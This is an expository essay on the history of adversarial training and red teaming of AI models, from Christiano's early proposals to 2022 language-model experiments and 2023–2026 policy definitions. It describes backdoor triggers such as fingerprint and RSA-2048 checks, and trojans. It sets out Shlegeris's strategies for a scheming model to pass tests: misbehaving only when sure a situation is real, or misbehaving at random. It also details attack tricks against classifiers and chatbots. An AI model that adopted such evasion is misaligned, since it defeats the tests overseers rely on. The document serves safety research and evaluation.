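Even a strong and honest adversary may not be enough, because a system can recognise some inputs that no adversary can construct. Christiano's discussions of the problem use examples from cryptography. The SHA-1 function turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint of a short message takes a tiny fraction of a second, but finding a message that matches a randomly chosen fingerprint takes about $2^{160}$ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second would need more than $10^{22}$ years.

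A system could behave perfectly except when a message has one particular fingerprint. The system can easily check a message's fingerprint, but the red team can't produce a message that matches, even if it knows the fingerprint. Such a message won't turn up by accident either. But someone who chose a message, computed its fingerprint and then planted the rule in the system could trigger the bad behavior at any time.

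*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes another of Christiano's examples, which uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had published those primes in 2019. A deceptive model, meaning one that behaves well in training in order to do something else later, could wait until it saw them. The red team could not produce this input without factoring the number itself, but somebody may well publish the primes after the model's release. The model only has to check the primes, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

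Ordinary failures may also become too rare to find. In 2018 Christiano asked readers to suppose that finding the Nth failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The 20th failure then takes about 12 days, the 25th about a year, and the 30th about 34 years. An adversary that works a thousand times faster gains only about ten more failures in the same time, since

$$1{,}000 \approx 2^{10}.$$

Christiano concluded that a deployed system would inevitably fail in ways the adversary had missed, because the world is far more complex than the system's training.

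The formula is an assumption, and the benefit of a speed-up depends heavily on it. If the Nth failure took $N^2$ seconds, a thousandfold speed-up would let the adversary reach about 32 times as many failures. With either formula, the red team doesn't know how many failures remain.

### Making the search easier

Because extra effort may help the adversary so little, Christiano looked for ways to make its task easier, such as giving it access to the model's internals. If the adversary can see that the model checks for a particular fingerprint, it knows there is something to investigate, even if it can't produce a matching message.

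He illustrated the value of this with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens simulated human evolution to breed mathematicians, then took some humans out of the simulation to solve problems. The humans might solve every problem faithfully, but only because they believed they would die otherwise. Behavioural tests would never reveal this. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they could predict that the humans would behave very differently once they saw a chance to escape.

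Christiano thought this approach was more promising for malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence towards a bad end, than for honest mistakes. Training makes a model intelligent only in ways that help on the training data, so the parts that would plan a malign act must already be doing something during training, where an observer might find them. He warned against simply training away whatever the observer finds, because after many rounds only the failures that people can't understand might remain. He thought developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat a potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

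Another remedy was to show the system blurred or abstracted observations, so that the adversary would have less to construct. A car's planner might receive "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left" in place of a camera image. The adversary would only have to write a plausible description instead of producing millions of pixels. If each observation consisted of 20 yes/no facts, there would be only $2^{20}$ possible observations, about a million, and developers could test them all. Blurring also removes the exact details that a fingerprint check needs. However, the system loses information it could have used to do its job, and the number of possible sequences of observations would still grow quickly.

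Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe an input without producing it. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input. "A message that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid pseudo-input, although nobody can write the message. He required that it be easy enough for the system to behave acceptably on all permitted pseudo-inputs, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the system behaves unacceptably, if any exists. "Inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone" fails the first requirement because it assumes the failure that the adversary is supposed to demonstrate.

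Hubinger replaced this restriction with a probability. Let $\alpha$ be the adversary's description and $x$ an input that the system meets after release. The penalty for the system is

$$P(x \text{ fits } \alpha)\ \times\ P(\text{the system behaves unacceptably} \mid x \text{ fits } \alpha).$$

Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the system would misbehave on 90% of these. The penalty is $0.000001 \times 0.9 = 9 \times 10^{-7}$, or about nine failures in ten million inputs. The adversary gains little from a far-fetched description because few inputs will match it, so developers no longer need to rule out such descriptions in advance.

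The hard part is now estimating the second factor. Nobody can run the system on a message that nobody can write, so the judge has to infer what the system would do from how it works, as Hubinger acknowledged. In his version, the adversary may even offer "an input on which the system is unacceptable" as its description, which leaves all of the work to the judge. He wanted the judge to assume that an opaque system might be dangerous until the judge has evidence otherwise. The hardest condition to meet was then that some useful system exists whose inner workings are clear enough to convince the judge. He thought the approach had little chance without tools for making systems that transparent.

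### Latent adversarial training

Researchers have since tried a simpler relaxation, latent adversarial training, in which the attack changes the activations inside the network. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) used the name for a method of strengthening image classifiers whose inner layers were still highly vulnerable after ordinary adversarial training. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues applied the technique to failures that developers had not found.

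A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. Call the layers before some chosen point $f$ and the layers after it $g$, so that the network's output is $g(f(x))$. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, which gives $g(f(x+\delta))$. Latent adversarial training changes what passes between the two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

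The rest follows the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with $\epsilon$ as the limit on the change. Real networks seldom store a concept in a single number, but suppose one did, and that the number rises from 0 to 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048. No red team can write that input, but the algorithm can set the number to 1 directly and train the later layers to behave well anyway.

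The method relaxes the adversary's task by letting the attack produce some internal states that could never result from a real input. If no permitted internal change can cause a failure, no input that leads to one of the same states can cause one either. But some of the training may be wasted on states that will never occur, and the limit $\epsilon$ may exclude states that will. Hubinger's version weighs each situation by its probability, whereas this one uses only a distance.

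Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training by planting trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and then training the model on data without those triggers. They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training and with random internal changes of the same size. On an image classifier, all the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness came from latent adversarial training. By their summary measure, it improved resistance to 18 kinds of attack absent from training 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its advantage was equally large for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for trojans with natural triggers. On a classifier of violent text, the advantage was about 1%.

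Adversarial training also had harmful effects in the experiments. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to new kinds of attack. In some configurations, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made a language model more responsive to its trojan.

A later version of the method pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, reported that this targeted version beat R2D2, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, with 35 to 750 times less computation, depending on how one counts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studied how it affects the way models refuse requests. By 2026 it was established enough that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used it as a standard for comparison. In each round of that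 implementation, an algorithm makes 16 small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to move it away from a harmless answer and towards a harmful one, and training then corrects the model.

This is adversarial training without a red team in the usual sense. People still have to supply the harmless and harmful answers, but nobody looks for a prompt that would elicit the harmful one, and the training produces no list of discovered failures.

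### What a fruitless search shows

Christiano said in 2018 that the difficulty of avoiding worst-case failures was one of the most likely reasons why aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible. But he saw no convincing reason to give up on adversarial training, inspecting models' internals, or formal verification, which means trying to prove that no input causes a failure.

Shah was less hopeful. He thought an adversary with enough extra information could plausibly find every way for a system to fail. But he thought it would be very hard to know that it had, because that would take a strong argument that no failures remained. He had the same doubt about inspection, since developers probably couldn't guarantee that their tools would reveal every failure in a form they understood.

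*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has a similar gap. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. The sketch suggests that this training might be enough where a few mistakes are acceptable and training can continue after release. For stronger assurances, it proposes better exploration, including methods for finding the contexts in which a system behaves badly.

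A formula in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a sense of how little a clean test record proves on its own. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably on $n$ test inputs and will meet $m$ more after release, all drawn at random from the same source. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable act after release is

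$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million clean tests, a system that will handle ten million inputs has about a 91% chance of failing at least once. To reduce that risk to 1%, developers would need about 99 times as many tests as real inputs. Shlegeris considered it feasible to run only about 0.1% as many tests as real inputs, which puts the risk at 99.9%. These figures start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption, and developers who had good reasons besides the tests to expect rare failures would get a lower risk.

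The formula also assumes that the system can't tell tests from real use. Shlegeris considered a schemer, a model that intentionally tries to subvert its developers' safety measures, and asked what developers learn if they search hard for bad behaviour and find none. In his example, a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is a schemer, and wants to use the search to block 95% of schemers and no more than 10% of other models. A clean result must then be about 20 times as likely from a model that isn't a schemer as from one that is, a ratio statisticians call a Bayes factor.

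Shlegeris thought a search might plausibly achieve a factor of 2, and that even 10 would be really hard. The suspicion of 20% means odds of 4 to 1 that the model is innocent, and a clean result multiplies these odds by the factor:

| Bayes factor | Odds of innocence after a clean search | Remaining chance that the model is a schemer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 9 | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 80 to 1 | 1.2% |

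The factor of 9 corresponds to a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of model. To do better, developers would have to rule out every plausible way the test could fail.

He described two simple strategies that would let a schemer pass the tests. It could misbehave only when it was sure the situation was real, for instance after seeing a million tokens (word fragments) of realistic work at an AI company, including research papers that did not exist when it was trained. Faking all of that without a mistake would take a huge effort. Or it could misbehave on a small, arbitrary share of inputs, so that it would probably behave well throughout the tests but still do harm at some point after release. The second strategy works even if the model can't recognise a test, but not if it will have only a few chances to do serious damage.

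Models are so easy to fool that a strong enough search will probably make even an innocent one misbehave, and developers can't tell how much misbehaviour to expect from an innocent model. Shlegeris had the same reservation about latent adversarial training. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that if the behavioural search has found nothing, evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade other people.

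The argument applies much less when a search succeeds. Shlegeris thought a careless schemer might fall for a simple trap, which could be extremely strong evidence against it. He recommended some red teaming for this reason, though he wanted rushed but reasonable developers to put three times as much effort into other ways of controlling an untrusted model. A more hopeful view is that schemers too weak to cause harm will have to keep behaving well, and developers can use the work these models do to build better tests for the next generation.

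Shlegeris also pointed out a conflict between using a red team's findings for training and using its searches as evidence. Developers have good reasons to train a model on artificial attacks, for example to make it resist jailbreaks. But a schemer trained this way may learn to recognise artificial inputs, or to be more careful when it suspects one. A similar search is then more likely to find nothing, even if the model is unsafe.

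## 2021 to 2022: the first experiments on language models

In 2022 three groups published experiments in which an adversary tried to get language models to produce harmful text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to attack another and called this red teaming. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research called their work adversarial training, although most of their attackers were paid people. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic also paid people to attack, but called this red teaming, which they defined to include updating the model afterwards.

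The names are a poor guide to what each group did:

| Study | Its name for the work | Attacker | Target | Judge | Use of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Adversarial training | Contractors, some with a software tool | A classifier that filters stories | People | Retrained the classifier in three rounds |
| Perez and colleagues | Red teaming | A language model | A chatbot built on the same model | A classifier | Analysed them, without retraining |
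| Ganguli and colleagues | Red teaming | 324 crowdworkers | Four types of AI assistant in three sizes | The attackers, and a model trained on their choices | Trained two of the four types |

In a 2019 project called "Build it Break it Fix it", people wrote messages to fool a detector of offensive language, and the researchers retrained the detector on those messages. Ziegler and colleagues considered this the method most similar to their own.

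### Redwood's injury classifier

Christiano proposed the project, which closely follows his 2016 model of a catastrophe, a judge and an adversary. The system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. The new sentence counts as a catastrophe if it introduces a physical injury to any character. Redwood chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them and a fairly small model can learn to detect most of them.

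A language model that Redwood had trained on fan fiction wrote the new sentences. Redwood did not change this generator, but trained a second, smaller model, the classifier, to estimate the probability that a sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator wrote another. The classifier was therefore the defender, and an attack succeeded when the classifier accepted a sentence that introduced an injury.

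Redwood chose a failure that people had to judge, though it could have chosen one that a computer program can check. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, gave Filan two reasons in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He thought researchers would eventually have to face tasks that nobody can specify formally, and that if they had an automatic judge, they would be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult people.

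The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of a prompt and a continuation. Redwood then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote prompts and continuations on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if the score was below 5% and they believed that it contained an injury. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data.
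- GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, reworded the contractors' snippets. Redwood kept only the versions that got past the classifier, which added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When they clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. This added 4,904.

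The highlighting used the gradient of the classifier's score, much as the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss, but a person decided which words to change and whether the result still described an injury. Contractors also labelled every snippet before it went into the training data, and found injuries in only 46% of the handwritten snippets and 21% of the paraphrases. Without this check, the classifier would have been trained on many snippets wrongly labelled as describing an injury.

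Redwood also tried to train a language model as the attacker, without success. It had theoretical grounds to expect difficulty, because an attacker and a classifier that start as copies of the same model have roughly the same knowledge. If the attacker can reliably write descriptions of injuries, the classifier should be able to learn to recognise them.

Training did make attacks slower. Contractors needed the following average times to find one new failure:

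| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The times without the tool come from a small experiment, and the 44 minutes could plausibly be anything from 31 to 67. Ziegler and colleagues reported in their abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings that the time for these attacks tripled, but in the revised paper they reported an increase by a factor of 2.2.

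The final classifier also caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions, and most of the snippets that fooled it would have fooled those versions too. Retraining had apparently fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

Doubling the time a contractor needs to find a failure is still a small gain for a system that is supposed never to fail. One reader of Redwood's first report had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. The time would have to double 13 times, starting from 13 minutes, to reach about 1,775 hours per failure, or roughly a year of work.

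Redwood also measured how often the classifier failed when nobody was attacking it. Among 100,033 ordinary snippets, labellers found 2,447 with injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. An intermediate version missed three, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because a classifier that misses two on average would miss three or more in about 32% of such tests.

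Most of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The system rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, and so discarded around a quarter of the harmless snippets in the test. When readers compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Ziegler and colleagues left open whether such a strict threshold would preserve quality as well on more open-ended tasks.

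Ziegler told Filan that the two measurements loosely correspond to two strategies a deceptive model could use, which Shlegeris also described later. Attack times are relevant to a model that waits for a clear sign that it is in real use, and the failure rate on ordinary snippets is relevant to one that misbehaves rarely and at random. Adversarial training had improved only the attack times, and Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing".

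### Redwood revises its claims

Four months after the paper first appeared, Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. But they still found failures just by sampling at random, and adversarial training hadn't removed the worst ones.

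Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, found a glaring classifier error in about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool. After a gentle scene in a garden, the continuation begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", then turns into nonsense about patrol vehicles and watercraft. The nonsense came from repeatedly swapping words for others that lowered the classifier's score. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter.

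A commenter, Quintin Pope, reported that GPT-3 also misjudged this snippet when he simply asked about it, but got it right when he told it to work through the text step by step. Thomas replied that another model's success was unsurprising, since he had built the attack against Redwood's classifier, and that the important question was how easily someone with the same tool could break the model being tested.

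Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the attacks. If snippets written with the tool tend to contain odd combinations of words, the classifier can learn to give odd wording a higher score. The contractors will then need longer to get a snippet past it, even if it is no better at recognising an injury in ordinary prose.

Redwood updated the classifier only once while it was collecting the tool-assisted snippets, and many contractors kept using the same simple tricks. Frequent retraining might have prevented this, because the classifier would soon have caught snippets with recognisable signs, and contractors would have had to write more natural ones.

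The contractors' instructions also worked against the aim of the project. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In one, a character's remark hints that somebody's throat was cut the day before. As a result, the classifier was trained on few obvious injuries, such as exploding eyes. It was also too small to learn much from the few thousand snippets it received. With a 50% threshold, it would have let through more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted snippets, most of which the labellers had judged to contain injuries.

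The classifier could also fail simply because it did not understand a story. Christiano had expected mistakes of this kind from the start, but he was worried about a different failure, in which a model waits for an opportunity to do harm. A larger model would misunderstand fewer stories, but Ziegler pointed out that this improvement would teach researchers little about alignment.

He suggested counting only vividly described injuries, and training the generator itself to avoid them. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because it couldn't describe an injury vividly. A model that did fail would need to understand something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid such descriptions.

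Ziegler thought that many of the project's failings could have come from poor choices in the training, so he did not regard it as a clean negative result either. He concluded that a team that makes lots of mistakes is unlikely to achieve robustness easily, which seems about right. The experiment is good evidence that the time needed to find an attack can double while serious failures remain, but weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks where a program could check for failures and the team could retrain a model far more often.

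### "Adversarial example" and "red team"

Redwood's use of "adversarial examples" confused some readers. One was used to the older, narrower sense of a small change to an input that alters the model's answer. He spent a couple of hours on the paper and related posts before accepting that Redwood did not use the term that way. Several times he stopped at a sentence that seemed wrong, then remembered that Redwood's contractors could write anything they liked. Another commenter replied that the term had never been as specific as he assumed.

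The difference affected how people thought the research should be done. One reader asked why Redwood hadn't taken snippets that people had already labeled injurious and used a program to alter them without changing their meaning. The altered snippets could usually keep their labels, just as an altered picture of a 3 is still a 3. This would have been much cheaper than paying people to write and label new snippets, but it would have covered only variations on injuries people had already thought of.

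Thomas later agreed with a commenter that the right comparison was with research in which people search for a language model's mistakes and collect them as data. His examples were the reasoning dataset Adversarial NLI and Meta's Dynabench platform. He added that a Dynabench model for judging whether a text is positive or negative seemed substantially less robust than Redwood's classifier.

Surge AI, one of the firms that supplied Redwood's contractors, calls such contractors an "AI Red Team" in *How would a language model save Princess Peach?* Surge describes a loop in which the red team looks for inputs on which a model fails, the developers retrain the model on them, and the red team attacks again until failures are almost impossible to find. Ziegler and colleagues called this loop adversarial training. Surge used its work for Redwood as an example, although a contractor with the tool could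 still break the final classifier in under half an hour.

Surge AI also described some of the contractors' tricks. In one story, Harry will bleed to death unless Gandalf heals him within a minute. The continuation mentions only that Gandalf's wand stayed in his pocket, which implies that Harry dies. Other snippets used rare words, such as "falarica", an ancient weapon. Surge noted that a bonus for each successful attack would encourage people to reuse a trick that works instead of finding the new ones that developers need.

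### A language model as the red team

Perez and colleagues wanted to find failures without paying people to write every test. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker, which wrote the tests, was also Gopher but with different instructions. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had provoked chatbots, judged whether each reply was offensive.

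In the simplest method, the researchers gave the attacker the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and let it continue the list. They collected half a million different questions this way. The judge classed 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, a total of 18,444 failures, even though the researchers had not requested provocative questions in the heading.

The next method put five of these questions into the attacker's instructions as examples. It favoured questions that had worked, choosing each with a probability proportional to

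$$e^{r/T}, \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{10},$$

where $r$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. A question with $r = 0.9$ was therefore $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times as likely to become an example as one with $r = 0.1$. This produced more offensive replies from questions that were about as varied as before. Training the attacker directly on the successful questions worked about as well but gave less variety.

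Perez and colleagues also trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, using a reward of $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive. The reward is 0.69 when $r$ is 50% and 4.6 when it is 99%. An attacker trained on this reward alone may keep repeating one successful question, so the researchers penalized it for moving too far from its original way of writing.

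With the weakest penalty, over 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, a question the chatbot answered badly. A high attack success rate can thus come from finding the same weakness thousands of times. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those that paid people had written for an earlier study.

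The automated attacker found some weaknesses that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the data from the human attackers. People used offensive language in 36% of their questions, compared with 2.3% for the simplest automated method. The researchers recommended using both human and automated attackers.

The researchers then changed the attacker's instructions to look for other harms. When asked for a phone number, the chatbot sometimes gave a real number as its own, including a hospital's. In another test, 1,709 replies to the half million questions repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made later offensive replies more likely.

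Every count of offensive replies depends on the judge, which was itself a language model. Perez and colleagues warned that it might flag harmless replies or miss whole kinds of failure, and recommended that people check its findings where necessary.

This is why Redwood could not simply borrow the method. A reader of its report suggested doing so, then noticed the problem himself. Redwood's classifier was the target, so using it as the judge would find only the injuries it already recognised. People would have to check the snippets to find the others, and the method would then save much less work.

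The chatbot built from Gopher was an easy target because the researchers had only given it written instructions to behave well, without training it to resist attack. Gopher's success against it may therefore not contradict Redwood's argument that an attacker built from the same model should struggle. The researchers even thought that using the same model helped, since the attacker would probably have information about the things that caused the chatbot trouble. In one case, the attacker generated a request for the email address of a specific organisation or person, and the chatbot had memorised the address.

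At DeepMind in 2022, Perez and colleagues used "red teaming" to mean searching for failures. They did not retrain the chatbot, but they discussed how developers might fix the failures, which they called "blue teaming". For example, a tasteless joke about dyslexia occurred 546 times in the training data, so developers could remove it before training the next version. They also suggested training the attacker and target together to keep finding and fixing failures, an idea researchers took up in later work on self-play.

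### Crowdworkers against four types of assistant

Ganguli and colleagues used the failures they found for training, so their red teaming was closer to Redwood's adversarial training than to DeepMind's red teaming. They asked crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and make it say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the assistant gave two replies and the attacker picked the more harmful one. The attacker therefore had two chances per message, and the researchers got a labelled comparison for training.

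From comparisons like these, they trained a preference model, which gives a low score to a reply that the attackers would probably consider harmful. Nobody had to define "harmful" in advance. The researchers then compared four types of assistant:

- A plain language model that had seen one example of a conversation.
- A prompted model that had seen 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
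- A rejection sampling model, which wrote 16 replies and let the preference model pick the two least harmful.
- A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in this case to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers made 17,739 of the attacks on the largest prompted model, because the researchers used those attacks to train the preference model. The crowdworkers then attacked the assistants that used the preference model, so the experiment completed one cycle of attack, training and renewed attack.

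The study's main result was that, by the preference model's scores, the RLHF assistants became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three types. But the RLHF assistants had been trained to get high scores from the same kind of preference model, and the crowdworkers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type. The larger RLHF assistants may really have been safer, or they may partly have been better at satisfying the preference model.

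Assistants that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at any size. Like Redwood's filter, rejection sampling left the text generator unchanged and used a second model to discard bad outputs. The researchers thought these assistants were harmless largely because they gave evasive answers. Redwood's quality test was meant to detect this kind of drawback.

Prompting made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers because it had worked well in their earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts. They suggested that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a person who can change tactics during a conversation.

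People often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale, and at most 0.55 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The crowdworkers might also have lacked the knowledge to judge some answers, such as instructions for making a bomb.

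The search was narrower than the number of attacks suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by reusing a template, such as asking for an insult beginning with each letter in turn. None of the attacks asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would say offensive things when asked to play a malicious character, but the published data contains no attacks of this kind.

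### Finding failures without training on them

In 2021 Christiano explained why he was excited about Redwood's project and distinguished two uses for the failures it might find. In adversarial training, developers run an AI on simulated situations in which it could do serious harm. If it tries to, they adjust the model and continue. In adversarial evaluation, they look for the same failures to learn whether the model has a problem. Kohli and colleagues had already separated testing from training in 2019, but Christiano gave a reason developers might sometimes choose not to train on the failures they find.

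Christiano's reason was overfitting, which means learning the training examples too specifically. Suppose a red team finds 50 situations in which a model hides what it can do. Training on those 50 may make the model honest in those situations and very similar ones, while it still hides its abilities elsewhere. The developers would also lose their evidence, because the model would now pass the tests that had revealed the hiding. He thought they might do better to change something else about how they build the model. The telltale signs that Ziegler later suspected in Redwood's data are a mild version of the same problem.

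Christiano wanted AI companies to have large "adversarial evaluation departments" that try extremely hard to make a model deliberately cause harm, undermine safety measures or hide its abilities. They could use implausible situations and switch off safeguards to make failures easier to find. He also wanted somebody to test the red team by planting artificial problems and checking whether it noticed them. He thought leading companies could realistically have teams of 20 or more people doing this within ten years.

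He thought evaluation would be especially important if companies improvised their approach to safety. Evaluation alone would not establish that a model is safe, and it could fail if the model was much smarter than the red team and its AI helpers. He expected automated red teaming to become more important than human red teaming, but thought that people working with AI tools, as Redwood's contractors did, were a better guide to future practice than simple automatic methods.

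Developers who do train on failures still need to evaluate the model afterwards. Redwood learned that its contractors needed twice as long to find failures only because it had them attack the retrained classifier, and it learned about the exploding eyes only because Thomas kept attacking the classifier after the paper was published.

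## 2023 to 2026: red teaming defined as testing in policy and research

Governments began to write red teaming into their AI policies in 2023. They mostly used the term to mean searching for failures, as Perez and colleagues had, rather than Christiano's full loop of searching and retraining. Governments often expect developers to address the failures, but the policies don't specify whether to do so by retraining the model, adding a filter or restricting who can use it.

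### Official definitions

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contains an influential definition of AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, this testing often happens in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers, and dedicated red teams do most of it, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour or risks of misuse.

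The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the order's definition is broader than the usual meaning in security, where a red team imitates an attacker. Under the order, red teaming need not involve an attack or look for security flaws. A structured check of whether a hiring model penalizes women could count, even if nobody played an adversary.

The order covered responses to failures in a separate reporting requirement. Companies building the most powerful models had to give the government their red-team results and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". Either retraining the model on the prompts that made it fail or adding a filter would qualify as a mitigation.

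Improving performance on the same tests is a weak goal because the model can overfit to them, as Christiano had warned. To show a government official that the model was safer, the company would have to report results on prompts it had kept out of training.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. A computing cluster running at $10^{20}$ operations per second would take about 12 days to do $10^{26}$ operations. A model whose dangerous abilities put it in the order's main category stayed there even if safeguards kept users from reaching those abilities, so training a model to refuse requests about weapons would not have released its developer from reporting.

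President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but much of its definition survived. In March 2025 NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI whose glossary again defines red teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. The new definition omits the order's references to developers and dedicated teams, so it could cover attacks carried out by a program. NIST's older security glossary had specified a group of people.

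The definition goes no further than finding the flaws. The glossary has an entry for adversarial examples but none for adversarial training, and the taxonomy discusses defences in separate sections on mitigation.

Biden's order had also directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to its risk management framework. The resulting Generative AI Profile (2024) describes red teaming as exercises that look for harmful behaviour and stress-test safeguards. The red team can be experts, members of the public, or people working with an AI. The profile advises organisations to analyse the results further before using them in governance and risk management. Using them this way may or may not lead to retraining.

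Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document "adversarial testing" in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Providers therefore have to act on serious findings, but the article doesn't prescribe how. By default, the requirement covers any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. An annex on technical documentation mentions red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, and lists fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) separately, as a way of adapting the model.

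The EU's Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also separates red teaming from training. It lists red teaming as a method for evaluating models, and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as a possible safety measure.

| Document | Status | Who attacks | What they attack | What happens to the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Mostly dedicated red teams, often working with the developer | An AI system | The company reports the results and its safety measures; no mention of retraining |
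| NIST's taxonomy | Voluntary | Anyone | An AI system | The definition covers only finding them |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | Experts, the public, or people with an AI | A generative model or system | The organisation analyses them for use in risk management |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 | The provider or outside testers | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider documents the testing and must mitigate systemic risks by means of its choice |
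| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The provider or outside evaluators | The same models | They inform the risk assessment; fine-tuning is one possible response |

The AI Act is the only one of these documents that now binds companies. None of them requires a developer to train on what its red team finds. That seems reasonable, since requiring retraining would rule out better fixes and might encourage companies to train on the tests that regulators rely on.

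More recent US policy also covers flaws in ordinary software. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) announces a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities at scale, in voluntary coordination with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Engineers can usually fix such a flaw by changing a few lines of code, without retraining a model.

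### Measuring safety and improving it

In 2025, after a workshop with people from government, industry and universities, CSET stated the testing view plainly: "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". A company that promises to red team a model for safety is promising to measure its safety, but the public often takes this as an assurance that the model will be safe. A red team can't give that assurance because it may have missed some weaknesses.

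Defining red teaming as testing is in some tension with the security profession's view that red teaming exists to improve defences. The two are compatible if the red team's work ends with its report and whoever acts on the report makes the improvements. In *Build it Break it Fix it* and in Redwood's injury project, the same researchers organised both the testing and the improvements, so the distinction mattered less.

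Red teaming is also currently a rather poor method of measurement. The workshop participants agreed that it has no established best practices, and many testers use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. Testing whether a model knows how to make a pathogen can give very different results from testing whether its safeguards stop it from telling anyone.

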